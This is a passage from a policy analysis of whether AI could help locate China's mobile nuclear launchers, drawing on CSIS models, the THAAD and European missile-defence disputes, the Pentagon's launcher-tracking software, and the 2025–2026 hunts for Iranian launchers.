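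CSIS later applied Wu's model to China's 2025 forces and to a notional 2035 force. Its results for silos and for mobile launchers rest on different assumptions and have different implications for AI.

The two or three silo missiles that CSIS expects at most to survive in 2035 are what would remain even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles. The text speaks of fully loaded fields, while a note to the accompanying chart assumes that half the missiles carry warheads in peacetime. With some 350 new silos, the result implies a chance of destruction of 98 or 99 per cent for each missile on either reading. CSIS takes the accuracy of American submarine-launched warheads and the hardness of the silos from earlier studies. The standard formula for one warhead against one silo is

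chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

where r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and c is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. If r is 200 metres and c is also 200 metres, the chance is 50 per cent. If the warheads are twice as accurate and c is 100 metres, it is 94 per cent, and a second warhead raises it above 99. The formula has no term for finding the silo, so the result comes from accurate nuclear warheads and would be the same if nobody had invented machine learning.

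CSIS's calculation depends more on China's launch posture than on any sensor. If China adopted a mature launch-on-warning posture and built a better warning network than the three early-warning satellites CSIS credits it with, it would have launched many of its missiles before the attacking warheads arrived.

The estimate that at most 22 mobile launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads, assumes that China had gone on high alert. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles in 2026: 104 for the DF-31A and DF-31AG, which carry one warhead each, and 28 for the DF-41, which may carry three. With the same mix of missiles, 22 launchers would have about 31 warheads, or fewer than 30 after allowing for duds. The model's 2035 force is larger because CSIS assumes that every brigade now deployed or in development has its full set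 of launchers.

CSIS takes the detection probabilities in this calculation from Wu's study, in which American sensors have several chances to spot the launchers during a crisis. CSIS also assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that Chinese planners stay cautious about how many of their warheads would work. AI is presumably part of that improvement, but CSIS does not separate its effect from that of better satellites, more satellites or better human intelligence.

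The result is bad for China but falls far short of disarming it. If 22 weapons are expected to survive and the losses are independent, the chance that none survives is less than one in a billion. Russia's position looks similar in a simulation published by the Russian International Affairs Council, in which a surprise American first strike destroys up to 86 per cent of Russia's delivery systems but apparently leaves about 30 of 180 mobile launchers. That corresponds to a p of about 0.83 for the mobile launchers.

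Missile defence could in principle stop the surviving warheads. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 essay by Pimpale, puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If China fired 30 warheads without decoys and the United States spread its interceptors as evenly as possible, about ten warheads would get through. According to CSIS, each warhead has a yield of 425 kilotons, and 30 of them would devastate American cities. But supporters of better homeland defences want future systems to be able to stop an attack of that size.

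The attack would also use up much of the American force. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, which leaves about 885 warheads. Assigning two to each new silo would use 700, leaving 185, fewer than two for each of China's current mobile launchers. Conventional cruise missiles would have to make up the shortfall, but a war with China might already have used many of them, and they lack the range to reach the silo fields deep inside the country.

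### Hiding against finding

Lieber and Press are the best-known advocates of the view that finding nuclear weapons now has the advantage over hiding them. They argue that accurate weapons have negated hardening and that better sensors are negating concealment, and they support this with geospatial analysis and unclassified models. A scholarly review for ISSF, an online forum on international security, summarises their argument about sensors. Drones, underwater vehicles, autonomous sensors and cyber espionage now add to what satellites and crewed aircraft collect. The new sensors watch persistently and send their data in real time, while Cold War sensors could observe only occasionally. In this argument, AI is one of several improvements that reinforce each other.

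Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who published a 2025 essay on the subject in *Foreign Affairs*, accept much of this. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that finding mobile launchers is a pattern-recognition problem well suited to AI. American sensors already collect more data than analysts can digest, and AI could shrink the area to search and bombard, possibly by orders of magnitude. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this is enough for a disarming strike. The attacker would have to destroy every mobile launcher, submarine, silo and bomber within minutes or hours, without being able to rehearse the operation. The defender can respond cheaply by putting nets over roads, using decoys, driving launchers faster, and moving them short distances at night or under cloud. Lalwani also asks whether a president would simply believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese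 nuclear weapon.

Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from sensor data taken at an oblique angle. Given data on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. The test dates from 2021 or earlier and image recognition has improved since, but overconfidence in unfamiliar conditions is still a fault that an attacker would discover too late.

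Edward Geist goes further than Winter-Levy and Lalwani. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he argues that AI may help deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine" that helps nuclear deterrence to hold. Fetter and Sankaran give examples of how this could work. Generative AI could imitate the radio traffic of a missile unit, so that a state could cheaply run hundreds of fake transmitters for every real one. Researchers have also found that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and that a change designed to fool one network often fools others. A defender could therefore train its own imitation of the attacker's software and look for camouflage patterns that defeat it, though it could never be sure that they worked on the real software. Disguise is also possible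 without AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked from the outside like an ordinary articulated lorry.

Some doubts about AI now look weaker. War on the Rocks summarises an argument by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson that there were too few pictures of launchers to train software to tell them from commercial trucks. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing and that the United States probably has many images of its own. Pictures of hidden launchers are more likely to be scarce, because a state has good reason not to display those launchers before a war.

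MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that the models vastly underestimate how hard launchers are to track, because they implicitly assume that crews operate them less well than they could. If this is right, the survival figures for China are too low, at least for a force that has practised hiding.

Much of the dispute is about radar. Camera satellites can photograph the ground only in daylight and clear weather, which Fetter and Sankaran put at about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but costs more. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and a similar sum to run for 20 years. It would have been able to image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million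 each, but each covers ground at about a hundredth of the rate of those in the 2007 design. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion for one more of the large satellites. By that measure, the price of coverage has fallen less than the price of a satellite, although a hundred small satellites would pass overhead far more often.

Pimpale thinks AI could remove this obstacle by making the satellites and interceptors much cheaper to develop and produce. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI, and he estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build a disarming capability. He expects the leader to counter the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones. Fetter and Sankaran, by contrast, think "technologically mature and determined adversaries" can offset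 the danger to their forces. The disagreement is about how long a defender has to adapt. A defender can deploy nets and decoys in weeks or months, so the doubters have the better case unless the defender fails to notice the threat. Winter-Levy concedes that this sometimes happens. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, but it could never track them well enough to destroy them all at once.

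### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and nearly every other signal except low-frequency sound. AI could help by picking faint signals out of noise and by combining sonar with magnetic sensors and radar images of the sea surface. But Fetter and Sankaran find that physics limits what these sensors can detect. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves on the surface. A conventional magnetic sensor can detect a magnetically quiet submarine at a few hundred metres, and a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit might detect one at 10 kilometres.

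American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of Russia. If each drone could reliably detect submarines within 5 kilometres, searching that area once a day would take 10,000 drones in constant flight, about the number of airliners in the air at any moment. Searching is much easier when submarines have to pass through a strait or stay in a small protected sea, as China's probably would. China's submarines are also noisy, and it keeps only one of its six on patrol, which by the Bulletin's count carries 12 single-warhead missiles. A system built against a regional state would threaten these submarines only if it covered the same water, so sensors outside a North Korean port would detect them only if they passed nearby.

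### How much of a regional tool would carry over

No public model from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate what AI adds to a strike on nuclear forces. CSIS models updated forces but takes its detection probabilities from a 2020 study. Pimpale calls the essay's analysis qualitative, because much of the information needed for a full calculation is secret or hard to work out independently. Isolating AI's effect would mean simulating the same attack twice, with the same satellites, weapons and warning time, and changing only the software.

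The four steps from the start of the section allow a rough version of that comparison for the Korean case, using assumed values. Over North Korea, the builder's sensors cover a launcher's position 90 per cent of the time, the software recognises it 95 per cent of the time, a weapon reaches it in time in 90 per cent of cases, and the weapon works in 95 per cent. Then p is 0.73, and the builder would destroy 73 launchers out of 100. If the same tool is used against China, the drones stay out, so the builder depends on camera satellites and sees the launcher 30 per cent of the time. The software's recognition rate falls to 60 per cent, as in the earlier cross-border example. A weapon arrives in time in half the cases, which is generous, and still works in 95 per cent. Then p is 0.09, or nine launchers out of 100. Retraining the software to recognise every launcher the satellites see would raise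 the figure to 14.

These percentages are invented, but the order of the obstacles is realistic. Airborne radar and drones do much of the tracking in a regional war. Fetter and Sankaran note that they cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime and are vulnerable to its air defences in wartime. According to CSIS, aircraft can stay over an area until a launcher appears only if their side controls the air, and it does not expect the United States to be sure of that control over China. The nearest real case, Israel's hunt for Iranian launchers, followed years of infiltration that included smuggling drones into Iran. A state can reuse its software against another country, but it would have to put new agents and hidden drones in place there.

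Even the software would be only partly reusable against China. Drone footage mostly shows launchers from the side, and software trained on it would have to recognise Chinese launchers from above in satellite pictures. A similar change of angle caused the Air Force program to fail. The software that sorts satellite images, matches them with intercepted radio signals and assigns targets would carry over best, because it never depended on flying over the target. Fetter and Sankaran think that Russia or China might help North Korea or Iran learn to fool American recognition software. That could also reduce the danger to China, because a trick that worked for North Korea's launchers would probably teach China something about hiding its own.

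If the builder has no nuclear weapons or large stock of long-range missiles, a regional tool threatens at most the launchers close to the border. If a dozen of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers were training within reach of the builder's drones and the builder destroyed every one, 120 would remain, along with the silos and submarines. The United States, by contrast, already has the satellites and the warheads, and needs only the part of the tool that works outside the region it was built for. Whether that part would matter depends on the current value of p. At the level implied by the CSIS figures, China might lose a few more launchers. It would come close to losing its deterrent only if many other things, above all the tracking and the weapons, had also improved.

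## Earlier disputes over tools built against North Korea and Iran

China may object to a tool built for a Korean war even if the tool would threaten only a few of its launchers. In the best-documented dispute of this kind, China punished South Korea for much of 2017 over one American radar. Russia has opposed American interceptors in Europe for nearly two decades, although Washington said they were for Iranian missiles. Neither dispute was about AI, but in both a nuclear state had to judge from outside whether a system said to be for a smaller opponent could also work against that state's own forces.

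### The radar in South Korea

On 8 July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that American forces would deploy Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), which shoots down missiles as they descend. *What Really Bothers China about THAAD?* (Sankaran and Fearey, 2017) quotes the two governments' promise that the system was "not directed toward any third-party nations". The declared target was North Korea, which had perhaps 1,000 missiles. In 2014 it had fired two of them on unusually steep paths that South Korea's Patriot batteries would have struggled to defend against.

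THAAD's interceptors pose no danger to China's long-range missiles. According to *Missile defense and strategic stability* (Sankaran and Fearey, 2017), the interceptors reach about 200 kilometres outward and 150 kilometres up, and a Chinese missile bound for the United States would pass far beyond them. China objected mainly to the system's radar, the AN/TPY-2. In terminal mode the radar guides THAAD's own interceptors, but in forward-based mode it tracks missiles soon after launch and passes the data to other defences, including those that protect American cities.

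Wu Riqiang, whose exchange model CSIS later borrowed, had explained the worry in 2013. A long-range missile releases decoys along with its warhead, and in space a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so a defender cannot easily tell them apart. A radar close enough to track the release might show which was which. Wu thought this should count as China's "red line". Some Chinese writers went further and claimed that the radar would cover the whole Chinese mainland. Sankaran and Fearey say that would require a range of more than 4,500 kilometres.

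### How far the radar can see

Published ranges for the THAAD radar run from about 480 to 3,000 kilometres. The physicist George Lewis compared them in *THAAD Radar Ranges* (Mostly Missile Defense, 2016) and found that most of the difference came from assumptions about the target and how operators used the radar.

| Range (km) | Who gave it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | Raytheon, the manufacturer | a target the size of a baseball |
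| 600 | South Korean press | terminal mode |
| 870 | Lewis and Theodore Postol | a warhead, with the beam on it for a tenth of a second |
| 1,732 or more | US National Academy of Sciences panel | a warhead, with the beam on it for a full second and a weaker echo accepted |
| 1,800–2,000 | South Korean press | forward-based mode |
| 2,900–3,000 | an American general; Lewis and Postol | a missile still under power, long looks and no searching for other targets |

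A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. Seeing twice as far therefore takes 16 times the signal. Starting from Lewis and Postol's 870 kilometres, the range is

range = 870 km × [(σ ÷ 0.01) × (t ÷ 0.1) × (20 ÷ s)]^(1/4)

where σ is how large the target looks to the radar in square metres, t is how many seconds the beam stays on it, and s is how strong the echo has to be compared with the background noise. A warhead seen nose-on has a σ of about 0.01. A solid-fuel missile that is still burning has a σ of about 0.1, and if the beam stays on it for a full second, the formula gives roughly 2,750 kilometres. Lewis concluded that the American claim of a short range in terminal mode was plausible, and so was the Chinese claim that the radar could physically observe missile flights deep inside China.

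Sankaran and Fearey disagreed with the Chinese claim. They calculated the radar's range against warheads and decoys as 800 kilometres on favourable assumptions and 600 on more realistic ones. With the radar at Pyeongtaek, near Seoul, only one of the Chinese missile paths they plotted would cross its view, and only briefly. China could avoid even that by firing the missile on a steeper path. The United States eventually put the radar at Seongju, roughly 150 kilometres farther from China's launch sites.

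Sankaran and Fearey call 800 kilometres highly optimistic, but it isn't an upper limit, because it assumes that the beam stays on each target for only a tenth of a second. The National Academy panel allowed more time and got more than twice the range. It added that the radar's true, classified specifications would give a still higher figure. Sankaran and Fearey's argument is stronger on decoys. They estimate that telling a decoy from a warhead could take an echo five times as strong as simple tracking does. With s at 100 and a full second on the target, the formula gives a range of only about 1,030 kilometres. The DF-31AG brigade near Jilin city is almost 900 kilometres from Seongju, and its missiles would fly roughly north, away from the radar, so they would probably be out of range by the time they released their decoys.

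The radar could track some Chinese missiles earlier, while their engines were burning. Sankaran and Fearey reply that American satellites already detect the heat of every such launch. The radar might still add something, because it measures a missile's distance directly, which a heat sensor cannot do.

Another Chinese concern was the data a radar in Korea could collect in peacetime. According to a reader's comment under Lewis's article, the arms-control expert Li Bin argued that China fires some test missiles westward from its north-east, so the radar would track them from behind and could collect data that helps identify their decoys. If so, the data would remain useful to American defences elsewhere even after the radar had left Korea, just as pictures of launchers remain useful for training software after the drone that took them has left.

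The radar's two modes are the closest parallel to the AI problem. A US Army manual that Lewis quotes describes the hardware as identical in both modes, with only the controlling software, operating logic and communications differing. Crews can convert the radar in eight hours or less, and Lewis found no technical or legal barrier to doing so. But according to *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees*, an article in The Strategist, which an Australian think tank publishes, the interceptors in South Korea would be largely useless while their radar was in forward-based mode. That would discourage a switch during a war with North Korea, but much less during a crisis with China in which North Korea stayed quiet. Lewis thought China would surely be able to monitor which mode the radar was in, but a program that searches satellite pictures gives outsiders no comparable signal.

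### Was China's fear sincere?

Sankaran and Fearey think China objected because it feared that the United States, Japan and South Korea were forming a coalition to encircle it, with linked missile defences that would grow over time. They do not think the radar was the real reason. They point out that China declined Washington's offer of a technical briefing in early 2016, and that its foreign ministry said it did not see the matter as "simply a technical one".

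The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because China would have had to take American officials' word for any explanation of the radar's software. A fear that small defences will grow into large ones is also a fear about nuclear retaliation, though at a later date. Chinese weapons scientists had studied the question long before it was useful in an argument with Seoul. He and Qiu (2003), of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, analysed whether a THAAD-like system could stop strategic missiles and found that decoys, radar jamming and infrared stealth could potentially defeat it.

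THAAD's limits against North Korea gave China another reason for suspicion. A battery has six launchers with up to eight interceptors each, or 48 before reloading, according to CSIS's *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*. North Korea had 250 to 300 Nodong missiles alone. Kim and Park (2019), in *Deterrence under nuclear asymmetry*, also doubted that the system could protect South Korea against North Korean countermeasures. Sankaran and Fearey reply that it only has to weaken the first salvo and protect important military bases. That is a reasonable purpose, but the same bases would matter in a war with China, whose shorter-range missiles also threaten them, so China had a conventional military reason to dislike THAAD as well.

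### Retaliation and assurances

China put pressure on South Korea, although the United States owned and operated the battery. The conglomerate Lotte had given up the land for the site in a swap with South Korea's defence ministry in February 2017. Lotte relied on China for about a quarter of its overseas sales, and The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* describes regulatory interference as the most prominent disruption the company faced. Chinese inspectors closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, officially over fire safety.

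The dispute also hurt tourism. Chinese visitors made up about half of South Korea's 17 million foreign visitors in 2016, but their number fell by more than 60 per cent between March and October 2017, Quartz (2017) reported. The budget office of South Korea's parliament put the loss at 7.5 trillion won, or $6.8 billion. The Washington-based institute KEI estimated $7.7 billion, and found that Hyundai sold over 300,000 fewer cars in China than in 2016. The Bank of Korea estimated that the dispute reduced the country's growth in 2017 by 0.4 percentage points, according to CGTN's *S. Korean businesses look to recover from Chinese THAAD boycott* (2017).

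These reprisals fit both explanations of China's motive. A government that wanted to weaken South Korea's alliance would have chosen them, but so would one that sincerely feared the radar, because South Korea was the country most likely to give way. The reprisals were also far from nuclear escalation. China was not at war in 2017 and had time to apply pressure through trade, so the dispute offers almost no evidence of how it would treat the same radar during a war next door. Eric Gomez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought THAAD might lower the risk of nuclear escalation in Korea while raising it with China, because it gave China strong incentives to change its nuclear doctrine and weapons. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since then, but it had much bigger reasons to do so than a single THAAD battery.

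For years before the deployment, Seoul's standard assurance was that there had been no American request to deploy THAAD, no negotiations and no decision. That changed in July 2016 with the decision to deploy. In October 2017 Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha gave parliament new assurances that South Korea was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day, China and South Korea announced that they would repair relations.

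Chinese travel agencies resumed package tours to South Korea in November 2017, but Mothership's *South Korea bore the economic brunt of China's wrath in 2017* (2017) reports that their executives had been ordered to avoid Lotte. In December President Moon Jae-in visited China and promised to respect its concerns about the missile shield. Five years later, China's foreign ministry said that Seoul had also agreed to restrict the existing battery. Moon's successor denied that the 2017 statements bound South Korea, so a Chinese planner would have been right to discount them from the start.

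The THAAD battery is still in South Korea. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, its six launchers reportedly moved to Osan Air Base, prompting speculation that their interceptors were going to the Middle East. The launchers were back in Seongju by June, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026). Whatever the purpose of the move, people in South Korea found it easy to believe that the United States would send a system officially meant to counter North Korea to another war.

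### Interceptors for Iranian missiles

In 2007 the United States proposed to put ten interceptors in Poland and a large radar in the Czech Republic, to stop long-range missiles that Iran might build later. Russia said that the system threatened its own deterrent. American officials replied that ten interceptors could do nothing against thousands of Russian warheads, and were in the wrong place to catch Russian missiles. Lewis and Postol disputed the claim about location that year, calculating that the interceptors would be fast enough to reach missiles fired from western Russia at the American east coast. The Pentagon's missile defence agency rejected their figures. Nobody seriously disputed that thousands of warheads would overwhelm ten interceptors, so Russia's case depended on how the site might later be expanded or upgraded.

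Vladimir Putin proposed instead that the two countries jointly use a radar that Russia rented in Azerbaijan, close to Iran. Washington would consider this as an addition to its plan but not as a replacement. In November 2008 President Dmitry Medvedev threatened to station Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, in Kaliningrad, next to Poland. Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009 in favour of smaller interceptors on ships and at sites in Romania and Poland, and Russia set its threat aside. Russia then focused its objections on the last phase of the new plan, a faster interceptor that might have had some ability against intercontinental missiles. The United States cancelled that phase in 2013, but Russia's deputy foreign minister said that Moscow did not regard this as a concession. Russia kept asking for a legally binding guarantee, which Washington refused to give.

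Iran's agreement in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme tested whether missile defence in Europe was really aimed at Iran. Obama had said in 2009 that if the Iranian threat disappeared, so would the driving force for the system, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reminded Washington of this after the agreement. NATO answered, correctly, that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles, and construction continued. The Romanian site began operating in 2016 and the Polish one formally opened in 2024.

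By then Russia had also argued that the sites could be turned into offensive bases, because they use a type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. The United States said that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire them. In August 2019, days after leaving the treaty that had banned such missiles on land, it fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family on the ground in California. The Pentagon said that the test launcher differed from the European ones. Even so, the test suggested that the United States could convert a defensive launcher to offensive use by changing its equipment and software.

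Russia eventually did much of what it had threatened. It stationed Iskanders in Kaliningrad, and in 2018 Putin presented a glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as ways around American missile defences. The weapons were a response to those defences in general, including the interceptors in Alaska and California, and Russia might have built some of them anyway. In 2024 its foreign ministry said that the Polish site was on a list of priority targets. This targeting matters more for escalation than the new weapons do, because in a crisis with NATO, Russia would have a reason to strike early at a base that NATO says is meant to defend against Iran.

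The United States built the systems in both Europe and Korea, and it was the main nuclear rival of the states that objected, Russia and China. Both would have distrusted almost any American system near their borders. Their objections are therefore good evidence that saying a system is aimed at a smaller state does not reassure a rival, but much weaker evidence that a nuclear state would fear a tool built by a country it did not already regard as a threat.

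### The Pentagon's launcher-hunting software

In June 2018, Reuters reported on secret American research into using AI to find nuclear missiles before launch. In the report, available from Egypt Independent as *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program to find hidden nuclear missiles*, unnamed officials described several classified programmes that used AI to anticipate launches and track mobile launchers "in North Korea and elsewhere". The Trump administration wanted to more than triple one programme's budget, to $83 million. One source said the research included a pilot project on North Korea. The US military was already testing an early prototype of a launcher-tracking system that searched for patterns in large amounts of data, including images from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage.

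The budget documents that Reuters reviewed also included a plan to extend the launcher work to "the remainder" of the Pentagon's "4+1 problem sets", a phrase that usually meant China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. The Pentagon thus intended from an early stage to use its Korean tool against two large nuclear powers. This is strong evidence that a third state would be prudent to treat a regional tool as the first version of a broader one. The programme was also never a pure three-state case, since China and Russia were on the list of targets.

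An outsider would have learned little of this from the published budget. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2018), the budget book of one Pentagon development office, lists no project that matches the $83 million programme, but it does list similar work. Hoover ($74.5 million planned for 2019) and Carnac ($22.1 million) were to apply machine learning to existing sensors, and Third Eye was to provide real-time tracking and targeting. None of the descriptions names a country, and for most projects the specific uses are given in classified papers instead.

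Phil Stewart, a Reuters correspondent, told Texas Standard that the launcher project had gone from a concept to an early prototype, with some successes. Some officials expected parts of it to be usable in the early 2020s, while others in the government and Congress feared that the effort was too limited. No public account seems to record whether the programme was fielded, merged into another or ended. General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, warned Reuters that without safeguards AI could force the United States onto the "escalation ladder". He was concerned about the pace of American decisions, and the Reuters article does not discuss how China might react to a search for North Korean launchers.

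China's state broadcaster, CGTN, republished the report as *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program to find hidden nuclear missiles*, but Beijing does not appear to have made an official protest on anything like the scale of its campaign against THAAD. In principle, the software threatened China more directly than the THAAD radar did, because it was meant to find mobile launchers and its planners had China on their list. But the radar was visible and stood in a country that China could punish. How loudly a state objects may therefore depend more on whether it can hope to stop the deployment than on how dangerous the tool is, and silence about an AI tool would not show that China was unconcerned.

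### South Korea's plans to strike first

South Korea has its own system for hunting launchers. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, killing four people, Seoul adopted a strategy of "proactive deterrence". Sankaran and Fearey describe its central element, the kill chain, as a plan to detect signs of a North Korean missile or artillery attack and destroy the weapons on North Korean territory. Official plans suggested that South Korea might strike first if it saw preparations for a launch. Sankaran and Fearey add that this would require better missile defences, such as THAAD, presumably because North Korea would fire back with any weapons that survived.

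Seoul has since acquired much of the equipment for its kill chain. Between December 2023 and November 2025 it put five military reconnaissance satellites into orbit, one with cameras and four with radar, to observe North Korean sites about every two hours. It also has ballistic missiles with a range of at least 800 kilometres. The nuclear-armed Chinese brigade near Jilin city is only about 700 kilometres from Seoul, and satellites that cross North Korea also pass over north-eastern China. Of the real systems in these disputes, the kill chain most resembles the case of a regional power whose search for North Korean launchers could extend across the Chinese border.

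Yet China has publicly said far less about South Korea's kill chain than about THAAD. One explanation is that South Korea has no nuclear weapons and could threaten at most one or two of China's brigades, so Chinese planners see no danger to the deterrent as a whole. Another is that China cares mainly about what reaches the United States. An American radar on Korean soil could feed American defences directly, while South Korean satellites and missiles at least nominally belong to Seoul. Either explanation implies that China worries much less about a tool that a smaller state builds and keeps to itself than about one that could serve Washington. China might see the kill chain differently if South Korea began using it to fire missiles at launchers a few hundred kilometres from Jilin.

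## The hunts for Iranian missile launchers in 2025 and 2026

South Korea has never used its kill chain in a war, but Israel and the United States have hunted missile launchers over Iran twice, in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. Although Iran has no nuclear weapons, its missiles travel on trucks that hide in mountain tunnels and come out to fire, much as China's would, so the two campaigns are the nearest thing to a field test of modern launcher hunting. They also give rough and disputed values for how many launchers an attacker can destroy and how quickly, which exchange models have to assume.

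### The Scud hunt of 1991

Before 2025, most writers judged launcher hunting by the American-led search for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. When that war began, American intelligence did not know whether Iraq had 400 missiles or 1,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the newsletter writer Secretary of Defense Rock, draws on official studies to report that Iraq probably had about 36 mobile launchers, along with decoys. Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers, but after the war the Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Pilots saw a Scud take off on 42 occasions and could attack the launch site on only 8 of them.

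Iraq's rate of fire fell from 49 missiles in the first ten days to 39 in the next thirty, and officials took this as a sign of success. In February 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *New Strategy May Bring End to Scud Threat* reported 35 launches in the first week, 18 in the second and 4 so far in the third. Iraq fired about 30 more missiles before the war ended. The US Air Force's official survey attributed the decline to disruption of the crews' routes and routines rather than to launcher losses.

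That autumn, a secret Defense Intelligence Agency study, *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), found the evidence on Iraq's rate of fire suggestive but inconclusive. It concluded that future hunts would depend on narrowing the search area until aircraft could cover it. It also proposed applying the lessons of Iraq to hunting Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles. American analysts thus treated a regional hunt as preparation for one against a nuclear rival long before they had modern AI.

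Austin Long and Brendan Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), argue that American intelligence on mobile nuclear weapons has been far better than most experts believe. During the Cold War, underwater microphones detected Soviet submarines from hundreds of miles away and helped American submarines follow them. According to CSIS, Long and Green consider the Scud hunt a poor guide to hunting nuclear forces because the intelligence and the stakes were so different. The history supports them, since American commanders had dismissed the Scuds as militarily unimportant and had no plan for finding the mobile ones, whereas the United States spent heavily for decades on tracking Soviet missiles.

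Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked. Ross (2015), reviewing their article in *Article Review 41*, expected critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe intelligence capabilities. The article's argument is a good reason to distrust the near-zero result of 1991, but it does not provide a better estimate.

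### June 2025

Israel spent years preparing its first campaign. About 200 fighter jets took part in the opening attacks on 13 June 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the 12 days that followed. Drones that Israeli agents had smuggled into Iran disabled a significant number of launchers on the first day. Iran had said it was ready to respond to an attack immediately with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Instead, it launched over 100 drones about six hours after the first strikes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) gives the loss of launchers as the likely reason.

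For the rest of the campaign, Israel kept armed drones over the launch areas around the clock. The drones found and struck launchers, some shortly before they could fire. Israeli aircraft also hit missile-carrying trucks and the machinery Iran was using to repair launch sites. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Israel said its strikes had driven Iran's missile units from the west of the country into the centre.

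Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves combined, but only a few dozen in each later wave. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher who writes the newsletter Missile Matters, considers Israel's arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers. But he also notes in *Race to the Bottom* (2026) that Iran could still fire 40 to 50 missiles at a time several days into the war, and fired roughly 500 to 600 altogether.

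### From 28 February 2026

The second campaign lasted until a ceasefire on 7 April 2026, and the United States took part from the start. By 4 March, Israel's air force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers.

*The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes how the hunt worked. Iranian crews sheltered under tens of feet of rock and did as much of the preparation there as they could, because loading a missile and entering its flight data can take an hour. They could then set up, raise and fire the missile in as little as ten minutes at a prepared site, but might need 30 minutes more in a field or at a roadside. Once a missile took off, satellites detected the heat and relayed the position to drones and jets overhead, and the crew had to hide a truck up to 20 metres long before a weapon arrived. Drones caught other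 launchers as they left the tunnels.

The attackers also tried to make the launchers easier to find. They collapsed some tunnel entrances, apparently to force crews to use the few entrances under surveillance. The Jerusalem Post reported that drones watched about a dozen known underground bases. The United States also scattered mines on roads leading out of suspected missile bases, as it had in Iraq in 1991.

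Iran's missile fire dropped quickly. The United Arab Emirates counted 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three. Kasapoglu's *Operation Epic Fury* estimates that Iran fired roughly 350 missiles a day in total at the start and around 50 later, and attributes the drop mainly to the launcher hunt. But strikes had also killed commanders and cut communications, which made large salvos harder to coordinate, and Iran may have been saving its launchers for later. By the second week the decline had stopped. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives a steady rate of about 21 missiles a day at targets in the Gulf. The estimated share of launchers destroyed had hardly changed in a week.

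Israel's two claims are hard to reconcile. If 120 launchers were a third of the force in June 2025, about 240 survived that war. Yet Israel said it destroyed more than 300 in the first five days of the 2026 war, and analysts thought another 100 to 200 might remain. Iran could have built or repaired launchers in the eight months between the wars, and the 2026 count may include launchers for shorter-range missiles, which Iran did not use in 2025. Some of the launchers Israel claimed to have destroyed may also have been decoys or trucks, as in 1991.

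### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of what remained went up after the bombing stopped.

| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Share of pre-war launchers left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israel | about a third |
| 13 March | two Western assessments | 40% |
| 15 March | Israel | 30% |
| early April | Israel | 20–25% |
| early April | US intelligence | about half |
| early May | US intelligence, in The Washington Post | about 75% |
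| early May | US intelligence, in The New York Times | about 70% |

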